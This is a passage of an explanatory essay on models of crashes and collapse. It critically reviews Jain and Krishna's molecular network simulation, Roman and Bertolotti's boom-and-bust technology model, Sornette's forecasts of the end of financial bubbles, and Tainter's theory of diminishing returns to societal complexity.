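Meanwhile, in round 4,695, molecules 36 and 74 had formed a loop that received help from the core but gave none back. This did not affect the core as long as the core grew faster. In round 5,042, molecule 85 disappeared, leaving the core with only the original loop of 26 and 90. Both loops now had a growth rate of 1, but the newer one also received help from the older, so it outgrew the older loop. The older loop's share of the total fell to zero, as did the shares of nearly all the molecules it supported. The number of surviving kinds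 dropped from 100 to 3 in a single round.

The network recovered and then crashed twice more. In round 6,062, a newly arrived molecule completed a five-member loop that displaced the core, and the number of kinds fell from 89 to 32. In round 8,233, the loss of one molecule broke the only remaining loop, and the number fell from 100 to 2.

In 1.55 million simulated rounds, Jain and Krishna counted 701 crashes that each removed more than half of the species. In 612 of them, the old core and the new one had no links in common.

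| Cause | Crashes |
|---|---|
| A key member disappeared and no loop remained | 136 |
| A key member disappeared and an existing loop took over | 235 |
| A new molecule created a loop that took over | 241 |

The loss of a key member therefore contributed to 371 of the 612 crashes, but an innovation, old or new, contributed to 476. Jain and Krishna compare a new loop's takeover to cars making horse-drawn carriages and the trades that served them obsolete.

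The crashes follow from the rules of the simulation, but they have little to do with a singularity. The number of kinds of molecule usually grows exponentially during a recovery but cannot exceed 100, and a crash can come long after growth has stopped. Extinction in this model means that a molecule's share of the total falls to zero, which can happen while the molecule is still multiplying, as it did to the older loop in round 5,042. An economy that changed in the same way would lose most of its old industries, but its total output might still be rising.

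### Booms that feed on each other

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a model that produces repeated booms and crashes. It first describes one technology in terms of demand, supply and investment. Investment increases supply, supply reduces demand by satisfying it, and sales attract more investment. Demand then recovers towards a ceiling, the size of the market. If sales attract investment strongly enough, supply keeps rising after demand has begun to fall, and the market cycles between boom and bust.

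Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies, each with five neighbours. High demand for one technology enlarges its neighbours' markets, as the transistor enlarged the market for many other products. Markets in the model can never shrink, so every boom leaves room for a larger one, and the crashes tend to get bigger too. If investment responds strongly or technologies spread quickly between neighbours, the cycles become chaotic, and two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. Roman and Bertolotti report that demand finally collapses to zero.

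The equations produce booms and crashes, but not a permanent collapse. If demand stayed near zero, investment and supply would fade away. With nothing satisfying it, demand would then start growing again at 1 percent per unit of time. A chart could still appear to show a final collapse, because after a very large boom demand could fall so low that recovery would take longer than the simulation, or the computer might round it down to zero.

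Roman and Bertolotti chose the values to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not calibrate them to a real industry. They compare the chaotic runs with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) between 2017 and 2021, which also rose and fell erratically. They warn that AI could go through a similar cycle, and recommend slower investment and a faster spread of knowledge between fields. Their results only partly support this advice. A faster spread of knowledge prolongs growth in a simpler version without supply or investment, but helps cause the crashes in the full model.

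### Forecasting the end of financial bubbles

World output has only one history, so nobody can check how often its accelerations end in collapse. Financial markets provide many cases, and their bubbles end within months or years. Didier Sornette has therefore spent decades looking for prices that rise superexponentially and estimating when the rise will end.

*Crashes as Critical Points* (2000), by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, attributes the acceleration in price to the growing risk of a crash. Traders imitate each other, which makes it increasingly likely that many of them will sell at once. Investors will hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for this risk. Near the blow-up date, the price's growth rate goes to infinity while the price stays finite.

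Suppose a crash would cut the price by 20 percent and the hazard rate of a crash, added up over the whole bubble, is 2. If no crash comes first, the price rises by about 49 percent by the blow-up date, since e^(0.2 × 2) = 1.49. The chance of reaching that date without a crash is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. The date is the most likely time for the bubble to end, but a crash can come earlier or never.

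In this model, Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette assume the possibility and size of a crash, and the accelerating price follows from those assumptions. Accelerating prices are therefore evidence of a coming crash only if this mechanism produced them. Prices could also accelerate because a company's profits were accelerating.

The table lists four forecasts published before the event. Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou made three of them and worked on the fourth, the Shanghai forecast, with Bastiaensen, Cauwels and a colleague.

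| Published | Market | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | US shares (S&P 500) | A rally until about early 2003, then a severe fall lasting into 2004 | The index rose 26% in 2003 |
| 2003 | UK houses | The bubble could burst before the end of 2003 | Prices kept rising until 2007 |
| 2005 | US houses | A turning point around the middle of 2006 | National prices peaked in 2006 |
| July 2009 | Shanghai shares | The most likely end was between 17 and 27 July | Prices peaked on 4 August and fell more than 20% within the month |

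The forecasts for US houses and Shanghai shares were impressive, though Shanghai peaked a week after the stated window. The forecast for US shares got the direction of the market wrong, and the one for UK houses was about four years early. Four forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and successful forecasts are easier to find because failed ones tend to be forgotten.

In 2009, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried to ensure that nobody could alter a forecast or quietly drop one. It published a digital fingerprint of each document and released the document itself months later. The forecasts are still hard to score because Sornette predicts a change of regime, which can be a crash, a slow decline or just an end to the acceleration. The looser the definition, the more often a forecast will seem to succeed by chance.

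In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph (2013) examined 11 crashes of the Hong Kong stock market between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the preceding price rises fitted the model with parameter values in the ranges Johansen and Sornette had given. A fair test would also count the price rises that fitted well but did not end in a crash.

Even a reliable method for predicting stock market crashes would be of little help in predicting the collapse of an economy. Share prices can halve in weeks because they depend on what people expect others to pay, whereas output depends on equipment, skills and institutions, which usually take much longer to disappear.

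### Complexity that stops paying

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter explains how institutions themselves can become a burden. He defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity, such as specialised jobs, layers of administration and central control. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, and every addition takes energy, labour or taxes to maintain. They adopt the least demanding and most effective solutions first, so later additions bring smaller benefits for the same resources.

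Suppose a society with complexity C gets benefits of 20√C at a cost of C. At C = 100, the benefits are 200 and the cost is 100, leaving a surplus of 100. At C = 300, the benefits rise to 346 but the surplus falls to 46. The simpler society can cover a crisis that costs 60 from its surplus, but the same crisis would ruin the more complex one. Diminishing returns make the society vulnerable, and it then collapses because of a shock or because leaving becomes more attractive.

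Tainter's main cases are the western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands and the Chaco communities of the American Southwest. Rome's early conquests more than paid for themselves. After seizing the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC, the state stopped taxing its own citizens. Once expansion ended, the empire had to pay for its army and administration out of each year's harvests. Emperors cut the silver content of the coinage from almost 100 percent under Augustus to less than 5 percent by about AD 269. Later governments enlarged the army and raised taxes, and Tainter argues that many farmers abandoned their land or saw little reason to resist invaders.

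Tainter also cites declining returns in modern research, medicine and education. This resembles the economists' finding that ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, however, ideas need no upkeep, so harder discoveries slow growth without lowering the level of technology. An administration can shrink because it needs funding every year.

Tainter's theory is close to the opposite of a singularity, because in it expansion brings smaller and smaller returns before a collapse. It has no growth equation and gives no date for collapse, and a society with diminishing returns can survive for centuries if it finds a new source of energy or simplifies itself in time.

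Critics object that nobody can independently measure the complexity of an ancient society or the benefits it provided, so it is easy to conclude after a collapse that the returns must have been too low. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, also challenges the word "collapse" in many cases, since populations and traditions often continued under different rulers. Millions of Maya people, for example, are alive today. The book's main target is Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, but the objection applies to Tainter too. Tainter's definition allows for this continuity because it concerns political and social organisation, but collapse in that sense is much milder than the death of a population.

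Other scholars give more weight to drought in the Maya and Chaco cases. Tainter replies that complex societies exist partly to cope with such problems, so the failure to cope still needs an explanation. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2019), by Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, combines the two views in a model where a society lives off a stock of resources and supports a bureaucracy. As the stock shrinks, the bureaucracy brings diminishing returns, and some simulations end in rapid decline. This supports Tainter's idea that diminishing returns and decline go together, but in the model, resource depletion causes the decline.

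The eastern half of the Roman Empire is harder for Tainter to explain. It had the same coinage, a similar administration and many of the same enemies, yet it outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years. Tainter points out that it was richer and that it later survived severe losses by simplifying its army and government. Diminishing returns can therefore help explain why an empire was vulnerable, but wealth, geography and political choices also determined whether it fell.
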